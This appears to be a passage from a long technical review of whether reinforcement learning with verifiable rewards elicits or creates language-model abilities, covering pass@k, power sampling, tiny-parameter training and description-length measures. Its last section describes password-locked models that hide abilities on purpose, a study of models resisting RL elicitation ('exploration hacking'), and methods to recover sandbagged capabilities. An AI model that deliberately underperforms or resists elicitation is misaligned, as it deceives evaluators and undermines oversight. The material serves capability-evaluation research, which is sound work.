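RLVR on single functions seems to have failed because the model didn't learn to combine them. Unreliable steps can't explain the failure, since the model applied single functions correctly about 90% of the time and should have solved about 73% of the three-function problems if errors on separate steps were the only obstacle. More than half of its wrong answers ignored the combination, for example by applying only one function, and many of the others misread the order. After RLVR on pairs of functions, the model no longer ignored the combination, and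 most of its remaining mistakes came from applying a single function wrongly.

Single-step practice worked in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* but not here, probably because of the difference between the starting and finishing points. The models in that paper may already have been able to work through a chain of operations and needed only to do each one more reliably.

Yuan and colleagues' pass@k results also help reconcile the two sides of the dispute. On problems with one or two functions, the untrained model caught up as k grew, as Yue and colleagues found. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because the base models already had a high pass@k on the tests used, so RLVR had little to add.

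This is the strongest evidence so far that RLVR can add a skill, but the skill may not be entirely new. Llama's pretraining data surely included nested functions. The researchers had just fine-tuned it on single functions, which may have led it to treat every question as being about one function. RLVR on pairs could then have restored an ability that the earlier fine-tuning suppressed. The functions are also artificial, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that skills in realistic reasoning are much harder to separate.

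### What the model has to know beforehand

Controlled experiments can help answer this question by varying what a model learns before RLVR. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two models trained on the same RLVR data. The first had already learned the separate skills that the task requires. Its advantage over its pre-RLVR version widened as the number of attempts per problem (k) rose towards 512, which suggests that RLVR added new solutions. The second had learned from examples of the combined task. Its pre-RLVR version caught up by k = 32, so RLVR had mostly made known solutions more likely. The same algorithm and data can therefore produce the results that either side of the dispute would expect, depending on what the model learned beforehand.

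*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter requirement using chains of calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RLVR greatly improved performance on chains of three to five calculations if supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two. If the fine-tuning data had no chains, RLVR brought no improvement, even though the model could do the individual calculations. The paper notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One difference is that Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, whereas *Select and Improve* started with chains of three or more, on which a model with no prior training on chains may almost never earn a reward.

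Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen. It learned rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". For RLVR, they rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct letter. They limited answers to 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

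With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 at the two hardest levels. After RLVR, it could reliably solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, although the training problems came only from the three easier levels. It had begun to use valid shortcuts, such as going directly from "bae" to "a". Shortcuts became common only after thousands of training steps, and the model increasingly reused ones it had found earlier.

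Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off. It produced many shortcuts too, but most were invalid. According to the researchers, this is because imitation copies every step of a successful answer, including wrong steps that did no harm. GRPO also compares successful answers with failed ones, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures.

This experiment supports the view that RLVR can build new procedures, since the pretraining data contained none of the shortcuts. The token limit partly explains the result on the hardest levels, because the pretrained model might have solved more problems with enough tokens to apply the rules one by one. But the researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logic circuits. After RLVR, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced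 in 1,024 attempts before training.

The same study also supports part of the opposing view, because whether shortcuts emerged depended on how the pretraining data had organised the basic rules into longer reductions. In other work, the effects of RLVR also depended on pretraining. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who controlled the mix of pretraining data and found that RLVR tended to concentrate a model's answers on patterns it had already learned. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that versions of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on maths improved faster under RLVR and reached higher scores when they had more pretraining. That result is consistent with both views, because more pretraining could supply either finished solutions for RLVR to bring out or better parts for it to combine.

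### Whether a solution was possible or practical to find

A language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so in principle it gives some probability to every correct solution. Yuan and colleagues point out that, with unlimited attempts, any reasonable model would solve everything. It follows that the strictest version of the claim that RLVR only brings out what was already there is true of almost any training, including training that teaches a great deal. It also tells us nothing about what the model can do. (Evaluators often exclude the least likely tokens when sampling, as Yue and colleagues did, which can make some solutions impossible under test conditions.)

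In practice, whether RLVR adds abilities can depend on how many attempts the base model is allowed. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 because a laboratory can run that many, and within this limit the base models solved most of the problems that their trained versions solved. Someone with an automatic checker might be able to run a million attempts, while someone who has to test each answer in the real world might be able to try only two or three. With so few attempts, RLVR that raises a success rate from 0.5% to 80% is as useful as a new ability, whatever the base model's pass@1,024 was.

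*Primitives and Paths* warns that even a very large k is an imperfect guide to what training can achieve. Abdulsalam and colleagues' shortcuts are an example, because they could infer little from a thousand failures on a hard problem about whether the model had the rules from which RLVR could build a solution.

### Whether the skill works elsewhere

A model might solve more of its training problems without gaining a skill that helps on others. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They taught a model the basic operations of Countdown along with the string functions, then gave it RLVR only on problems that required combining string functions. Its accuracy on Countdown puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. RLVR on single string functions raised it to only about 20%. A model that had practised combining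 string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely, so the practice helped on a different task only when the model already had the basic skills for that task.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models directly on Countdown and examined how their success varied with the structure of the solution, which a single pass@k score doesn't show. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to use arrangements of operations they had not seen. But they remained weak on solutions that nest one calculation inside another on the right, as in 3 × (7 − (5 − 2)), even compared with other solutions of the same depth.

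Training on separate skills is less likely to carry over to problems that combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models with RLVR on individual maths skills, and they often scored above 69% on each one, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required two of the skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports better transfer in the other direction, with training on combined tasks also improving the separate skills.

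Combining learned skills may be easier in programming than in maths. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write simulations of objects bouncing inside boxes. The model practised features one at a time, such as rotating boxes or moving boxes. After training, 60–70% of its programs for unseen combinations passed every test, compared with almost none before. The paper suggests that a programmer can often combine two features by joining pieces of code, whereas a maths problem may require a new line of reasoning.

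Both *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* also included problems that require a different approach from anything in training, such as finding the special conditions under which a bouncing object repeats its path. Success rates on these problems stayed near zero. In these experiments, RLVR could make known steps reliable and sometimes taught models to combine them, but it did not lead them to invent new kinds of method. The models were small and the training was short by the standards of frontier developers, so these failures don't show that reinforcement learning would also fail at a larger scale.

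## How small a change to the model is enough

Another way to test whether training adds an ability is to look for the smallest change that produces the same gain. If sampling answers differently from the model before RLVR works as well as RLVR, the model must already have had the ability. If training still works when it can adjust only a few parameters, those parameters can't hold much new knowledge.

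### Sampling differently from the same model

The smallest change leaves the weights alone. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether favouring a base model's more probable answers could replace RLVR. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each answer x with a probability proportional to

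p(x)^α,

where p(x) is the answer's probability under the base model and α is usually 4. If one answer is twice as probable as another under the base model, power sampling should produce it 16 times as often. The method uses no training, answer key or marks.

Low-temperature sampling, which takes much less compute, applies the same power to each token's probability separately, and the results can be very different. Suppose an answer can begin with word A or word B. A leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and B leads to three answers with probabilities of 20% each. Ordinary sampling begins with A 40% of the time. Low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it begins with A only 16% of the time. Power sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 3 × 0.2⁴, so it begins with A 84% of the time. Power sampling can therefore avoid a first word that is probable in itself but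 leads only to improbable answers.

Drawing from this distribution exactly would mean adding up p(x)^α over every possible answer, which is impossible in practice. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it. The algorithm then accepts the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability

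min(1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α · q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)),

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. It makes ten such attempts before moving on to the next block. With answers of average length, the model generates about nine times as many tokens as in ordinary sampling.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, on Chen and colleagues' 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

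| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RLVR on the MATH training set | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of the RLVR gain on MATH500, and low-temperature sampling alone recovered 67%. Unlike RLVR, power sampling also kept the base model's coverage when the researchers drew many answers per problem. But the starting score is low. Wu and colleagues got 72.2% from the same model just by leaving out the chat template, so that change alone may recover part of what sampling recovers here. Power sampling's largest win over RLVR was on HumanEval with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, where it scored 73.2% against 13.4%. That gap is little evidence of how well sampling works, because RLVR had lowered the model's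 score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such methods don't draw from the intended distribution. With α at 4, Karan and Du's algorithm rarely accepts a new version unless it is more probable than the old one, so it moves towards more probable text and then gets stuck. A faster method, *Power-SMC* (2026), writes many drafts in parallel and repeatedly copies the more promising ones. When Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 drafts, within 64 tokens about eight of them held nearly all the weight.

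They then tried a much simpler method, which kept the four most probable of 16 drafts every 64 tokens and copied them. This brought Qwen2.5-7B to 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC* and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling. It did worse than low-temperature sampling on GPQA-Diamond, though *Power-SMC* barely helped there.

To test the intended distribution, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match it, using the base model's log-probability as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B began to write very short answers, because every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so short answers tend to be more probable. Answer length is more firmly set in the Instruct version, and its score rose from 73.1% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.9% to 41.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Milder sharpening, with α at 1.5, even increased its coverage over many attempts.

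These findings undermine the theory behind power sampling more than its relevance to elicitation. Whichever algorithm is used, it finds better answers using only the base model's own probabilities, without an answer key.

Power sampling helps much less on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B. On MATH500, it recovered 18% to 27% of the RLVR gain. These shares are lower than Karan and Du's partly because the comparison starts from sampling at a fairly low temperature, which already captures some of the benefit. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, power sampling was no better overall than greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it also raised the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, probably because a method that favours probable text also favours repetition.

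### Borrowing a few tokens

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain what to write next. By concentrating on those points, they made power sampling up to 12.6 times faster without losing accuracy overall. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar on AIME and saw no gain. They then asked what would happen if a trained model made the choices at such points.

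One experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO. At each step, a program gives both models the same unfinished answer and compares their most probable next tokens. If these differ, the program uses the trained model's token. Otherwise, it samples the next token from the base model. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the program took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model.

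| What the researchers changed | Accuracy on AIME | Share of the RLVR gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 10.0% | – |
| Answer begins with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Answer begins with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Everything (trained model) | 19.3% | 100% |

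A high recovery, such as the 90.5% here, is close to guaranteed by how the combined program works. It uses the trained model's token wherever the two models would choose differently. If the base model always wrote its most probable token, the program would therefore reproduce the trained model's greedy answer word for word, however rarely the two disagreed. The base model's tokens are sampled, so the match isn't exact. The more important finding is that the two models disagree at only one position in 25.

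To find the right 4% of positions and the right token for each, the trained model has to read the whole answer so far and use everything it learned in training, so the small percentage doesn't mean that training taught it only a few words. An average combined answer had 6,217 tokens, of which about 250 came from the trained model. Listing those 250 positions takes about 1,500 bits if nothing helps to predict them. The base model's uncertainty does help, so the true figure is lower, but choosing the tokens takes more bits. Each new problem also needs a new list.

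Each borrowed token also affects what comes after it, because the base model continues from the altered text. The combined answers were almost as long as the trained model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's. In one successful answer, the trained model supplied the word "Wait" after a total of 809, and a check for double counting followed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether simple rules could replace the trained model's choices. One rule forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it started a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Another forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Yet the trained model writes "Wait" almost six times per answer. In a sample of successful combined answers, under 3% of the borrowed tokens were words and prefixes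 of this kind, while three quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

The opening word, "Alright", is different because anyone can use it without access to the trained model. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 takes about 17 bits, and the same token works for every problem. This makes it the clearest case of elicitation in the study. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Adding "I" after it, as the trained model usually does, cut the gain by half, and the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. The researchers also knew which word to try only because they had already trained a model that used it.

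### Training a few parameters

A third approach is to train the model but limit how much of it can change. LoRA, a common way to make fine-tuning cheaper, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. Even the smallest LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable numbers, or parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, cut this to as few as one with a method called TinyLoRA. It replaces each weight matrix W with

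W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and capture the directions in which W acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and fixed before training. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. Changing one of these numbers therefore moves many weights at once, in a direction chosen in advance.

Training just 13 parameters with GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a test of school-level math word problems. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the model's score before training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the gain could be 15 points or about 3. The 88.2% figure comes from a different research team, whose test conditions may explain some of the difference between the two scores.

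Harder tests give better evidence. The next table shows the researchers' results from training the same model on about 8,500 difficult maths problems. The average covers six tests, including GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024. The first and last rows come from the other team.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
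| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Thirteen parameters produced about two thirds of the average gain from training the whole model, and 196 produced 87%.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, as much as the 26 characters of "Think longer; check twice." Anyone with the original model and the fixed random matrices could rebuild the trained model from those 208 bits, so training can't have added more information than that to the weights, no matter how much information the model's attempts provided. A body of mathematical knowledge wouldn't fit in 208 bits, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed for the extra problems it solved. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was there and only the style had to change, for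 example towards longer answers. But a short new rule would fit in 208 bits, so training could still have taught the model something.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than GRPO with so few parameters, scoring 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for GRPO. Morris and colleagues attribute this to what the model has to learn under each method. Supervised training teaches it to predict every token of a worked solution, including details of wording that don't affect correctness. In reinforcement learning, only the reward separates good answers from bad ones, and features unrelated to the reward cancel out over many attempts. The experiment can't show that this is the whole explanation, because supervised training also used the dataset's solutions while GRPO used the model's own. The researchers acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own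 answers might behave differently. If the untrained model really scores 88%, supervised training with 13 parameters made it worse, which would fit with the model losing some of its own effective methods as it learned to imitate the dataset's solutions.

Larger models needed fewer parameters. On the same six tests, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct made only 29% of its possible gain with 16 parameters. Morris and colleagues infer from this trend that models with trillions of parameters may need only a handful of trained numbers for many tasks, but this extrapolates a long way from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and the researchers mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

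*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a wider range of tasks and model families. Training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took between thousands and tens of thousands of parameters. The recovered share follows a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grows, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. "Up to half" is the best case, and the share doesn't measure how large the gap was. Still, the range of tasks and models makes it unlikely that small updates work only because of some peculiarity of Qwen or competition maths.

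### Measuring what a model learns in bits

The number of parameters limits how much information training can store, but most training runs store far less than that limit. Excess description length (EDL) instead measures how much useful information a model learns from its training data. The calculation starts with the loss, which measures how surprising the correct label is to the model. If the model gives the correct label a probability of p, the loss is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, and 93% gives about 0.1 bits.

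Donoway and colleagues record the loss on each of n training examples just before the model learns from it. They then subtract the trained model's average loss on new examples, L_test:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before the update − L_test), summed over the n examples.

Suppose two models each train on 100 labels, starting with a loss of 1 bit and finishing with a test loss of 0.1 bits. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 bits after a single example and stays there. Only the first term of the sum is above zero, so the EDL is 0.9 bits. The second model's loss falls evenly over all 100 examples. Its excess loss averages about 0.45 bits per example, so the EDL is about 45 bits.

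EDL can be interpreted as a message length. In this interpretation, Alice and Bob have the same questions and identical copies of the untrained model, but only Alice has the labels. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code that uses shorter messages for labels to which the model assigns higher probability. After each label, both update their models in the same way. The total length of the messages is the sum of the losses. EDL is this total minus the length needed to send the same number of new labels using the finished model. If the labels are random, nothing the model learns helps it predict the labels of new examples, so EDL is about zero even if the model memorises every label.

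Elicitation and teaching should also look different as the training set grows. In the first model's case, the total stays at 0.9 bits however many examples follow, so EDL per example falls steadily. Teaching can start slowly because a task may have many separate parts. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of K concepts, where each example teaches one concept at random and knowing a concept saves Δ bits. On average,

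EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

With 100 concepts worth 1 bit each, EDL per example is about 0.05 bits after 10 examples, 0.30 after 179 and 0.10 after 1,000. It rises while the model is still learning new concepts and falls once most examples repeat concepts it has already learned.

*Bits That Count* reports experiments with this measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion). For abilities the models already had, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of their best performance. Teaching models to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

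In the most convincing experiment, researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then trained it on a related task. The preparation reduced the information needed for the second task by a factor of about 10 to 100, and EDL per example changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. This is better evidence than a comparison of easy and hard tasks, because the researchers knew the model had the skill, having taught it themselves.

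EDL has limits as a test for latent abilities. It depends on the training method, so changing the learning rate can change the value for the same model and data. Learning the answer format can also distort it, since a model picks up the format quickly and may seem to need very little information. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself. EDL also doesn't show how a model makes its predictions, so a low value can reflect a shallow pattern that was easy to learn.

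Donoway and colleagues also discuss how a single label can be so informative. Suppose that a task has eight equally likely interpretations, and that seven of them predict "yes" for the first question and one predicts "no". If the label is "no", it rules out seven interpretations at once and gives 3 bits of information. On average, however, a label can't give more information about the right rule than the label's own entropy, although Donoway and colleagues claim that it can. A yes-or-no label gives at most 1 bit on average, and in this example it gives about 0.54. Their explanation of elicitation doesn't need the stronger claim, because a few bits are enough if a model only has to identify which of a few familiar tasks it is facing.

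### Elicitation as a change in probabilities

EDL looks at the training data. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, look instead at how training changes the probabilities of a model's answers. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. A large β keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The best possible solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

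p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β),

where p₀(y) is its probability under the base model and R(y) is its reward. This has the same mathematical form as the minimum of free energy in physics, with reward in the role of low energy. Power sampling is a special case. Talwar and colleagues show that the formula gives p₀(y)^α if the reward is β(α − 1) log p₀(y).

With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β), so a rare answer can suddenly become common.

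| Chance of a right answer before training | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.015% | 2.2% |

In a jump from 1% to 99.6%, the training only reweights answers the model could already give, even though the result looks like a new ability. Li and Liu call such changes "elicitation". They reserve "creation" for training that extends the model's accessible support, meaning the behaviours it can produce within a limited budget of sampling, search and training.

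They describe a model's possible behaviours as a landscape. The model reliably produces behaviours in basins, and training only has to stabilise them. Behaviours in the tails appear if someone draws enough samples, and rewards can make them common. Behaviours behind barriers require a series of improbable steps, so ordinary sampling rarely reaches them. Training needs something extra to reach these, such as search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools. A final group of behaviours is absent from the training data and never produced by the model, so rewards cannot reinforce them.

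On this view, supervised fine-tuning can extend what a model can do if the examples come from a stronger model or a long search, and reinforcement learning can amount to reweighting the outputs a model already produces if it stays close to the base model. Li and Liu respond to the objection that reinforcement learning has clearly produced new abilities by attributing those abilities to the whole system, including the search or interaction that found the successful attempts.

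The account helps sort cases, but it comes from a position paper without experiments, and its central concept is hard to measure. Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single way to estimate accessible support, which depends on the budget, just as pass@k depends on the number of attempts.

The formula also barely restricts the training runs in the one-example experiments. Wang and colleagues set the coefficient of their KL term to 0.001. With that value in the formula, training would multiply the odds of a right answer by e^1000, or about 10^434, so a right answer could become near certain from almost any starting probability above zero. In practice, these runs are limited by whether the model ever produces a right answer during training, which the formula leaves out.

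### Whether one example contains too little information to teach

The simplest argument for elicitation is that one maths problem contains too little information to teach a model much, so training on it must bring out something already there. In the wind problem, the base model gave the answer key's value of 12.8 in 6.3% of its attempts, so the key supplies only −log₂ 0.063, or about 4 bits, of information. The circle problem's key supplies about 2 bits.

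But besides the answer key, the model receives a mark for each of up to two million attempts. When 6.3% of attempts succeed, a mark carries about 0.34 bits of information on average, so the 1,024 marks in the first step carry up to 350 bits. Even at 99% accuracy, a step's marks carry up to 83 bits, or about 165,000 bits over 2,000 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the total would be about 23,000 bits. These are upper limits, and the model may use very little of this information, but even the lower total is thousands of times larger than the 4 bits in the key.

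A learner can gain a great deal without new facts about the world. Chess programs have learned to play better than any human from only the rules and games against themselves. They improved through computation, by trying moves and finding out which ones won. The marks in RLVR can work in the same way. A program computes them from the model's own attempts and the same 4-bit key, so they bring in no further facts about the world, but they can reveal which of the model's ways of working lead to a right answer, which nobody knows until the model has made the attempts.

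The argument is therefore sound for facts but weak for skills. Training on one problem can't give a model knowledge that is neither in the problem nor in the model, such as the properties of a chemical it has never read about. But it could in principle teach a better procedure, such as checking each step. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave a small model feedback only on whether its final answers were right, and it developed shortcuts absent from its pretraining data, although it was trained on many problems rather than one.

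We can't use EDL to settle the question for RLVR either. Donoway and colleagues define it for supervised training with fixed labels and say that extending it to reinforcement learning needs further work. In RLVR, the model generates its own training text, so the text changes as the model changes. And with only one example, the sum in the formula has a single term, the surprise of one label before the first update minus the test loss. The result could never be more than a few bits, however much the next two thousand steps changed the model.

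Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on MATH500 even when Shao and colleagues trained it with random rewards, so the amount of information in the rewards doesn't limit how much a model can improve. That result is much stronger evidence that fine-tuning elicits latent capabilities than the small size of the training set is.

A stronger test of the one-example result would train only a dozen or so parameters on a single problem, limiting both the data and the change to the weights. If 208 bits of change were enough to match ordinary one-example training, it would be hard to argue that the thousands of attempts taught the model a substantial new skill. Morris and colleagues' experiments make that outcome plausible, but they used thousands of problems and mostly models that had already been post-trained.

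## Tests on models whose hidden abilities are known

Researchers don't know the best score an ordinary model could reach with the abilities it already has. They can measure how much an elicitation method improves the model's score, but not how much ability the method misses. For example, training on the wind problem doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score, but another method might have raised it further.

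Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding abilities on purpose. They fine-tuned language models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password, which makes it possible to calculate

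share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (password score − locked score).

If a model scores 10% without the password, 50% with it and 46% after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has recovered 90% of the hidden performance.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. This standard is stricter than Chen and colleagues' definition, which also counts abilities that only fine-tuning brings out.

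### Unlocking with demonstrations

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. For most tasks, the researchers first trained a model to do the task well, then collected answers from a much weaker model, usually with 1 billion parameters. They trained the locked model to give strong answers when the password "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" came before and after the problem, and to imitate the weak model otherwise. Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish is quite stabby", so the model couldn't treat any odd sentence as the password.

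To unlock the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on correct answers to prompts that lacked the password. The demonstrations for code and maths came from GPT-4. The table also shows how well reinforcement learning worked when the researchers had no good demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers.

| Task | Demonstrations after which more added little | Final score compared with the password score | Reinforcement learning without demonstrations |
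|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | about 4 | close | recovered most |
| Competition maths | about 4 | close | did worse |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | about 4 | well below | recovered most |
| MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | a few hundred | close | – |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because its answers are single letters, which are less informative and easier to memorise than full written answers. A correct letter is also weak evidence of the behaviour the training is meant to produce, since the weak model would have chosen it at least sometimes.

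The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. On the task of explaining mistakes, the locked model had learned to imitate a strong model trained with a form of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the locked model on the strong model's answers brought it close to the score it reached with the password, but fine-tuning it on the reference explanations never did. Redwood Research raises a similar concern about human demonstrations, because a model may do best with strategies that no human would use.

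When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, an older and less capable model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often remained far below the scores they reached with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this result weakens the conclusions of an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

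### Unlocking one ability by training another

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems often unlocked abilities well beyond that set. The researchers fine-tuned the locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as one group of maths topics or one level of difficulty. In maths, this restored performance in the other domains as fully as training on demonstrations from all of them. When a model was locked on both programming and maths, demonstrations of one also helped with the other. The effect varied more across MMLU subjects.

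Training on one domain usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. But models with separate passwords were more weakly locked to begin with. They scored higher without the password and lower with it than models with one password for all domains, particularly when the domains were hard to tell apart.

Training on the wind problem also improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B across topics. The locked models were known to have their abilities before training, so their broad improvement after narrow training shows that removing a general obstacle can have this effect. This makes elicitation a more plausible explanation for the Qwen result, but doesn't prove it, because a newly learned general habit would also help across topics.

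### Unlocking with rewards alone

Greenblatt and colleagues started reinforcement learning from the locked model's own poor answers. In expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems once each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers. They repeated this 50 times, for a total of 32,000 answers. They also tried repeated rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers to the same problem.

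Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. They did worse in maths when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which solves so few maths problems that training had few correct answers to reinforce. When the locked model produced random text instead of weak answers, reinforcement learning couldn't begin to improve it. Fine-tuning first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often led to high scores in fewer steps.

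These experiments differ from few-example reinforcement fine-tuning because the model practised on hundreds of different problems. A closer test would train a password-locked maths model on one problem, marking each answer right or wrong, and measure how much this closes the gap between its scores with and without the password. Wang and colleagues' one-example runs used up to two million answers, about 60 times as many as Greenblatt and colleagues' expert iteration, so training at that scale might unlock even a model that rarely answers correctly without the password.

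Reinforcement learning can also fail because of how a model behaves during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on example answers quickly recovered the hidden abilities.

### Prompting and steering

Evaluators would prefer to avoid fine-tuning if methods that take fewer resources worked as well. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared it with prompting and activation steering. Steering pushes a model towards some behaviour by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The researchers used ordinary password-locked models and a more robust kind made with circuit-breaking, which trains the model's activations, as well as its answers, to be different when the password is missing.

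Prompting brought out the real ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning brought out the circuit-broken model's ability on programming tasks. Combining techniques also seemed to help. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the necessary access.

How well prompting works depends heavily on how the model was locked. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their MMLU model to answer badly even when the prompt included a correctly answered example, which would make that kind of prompting less useful. They made no special effort to protect their other models against clever prompts, and they warn that these models are a poor test of prompting methods.

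The kind of steering used may explain why steering did poorly. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set a few components of the activations to the values they have when the model answers properly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on eleven password-locked models, matching fine-tuning. The method worked because these locks open once a component passes a threshold, but it failed on circuit-broken models.

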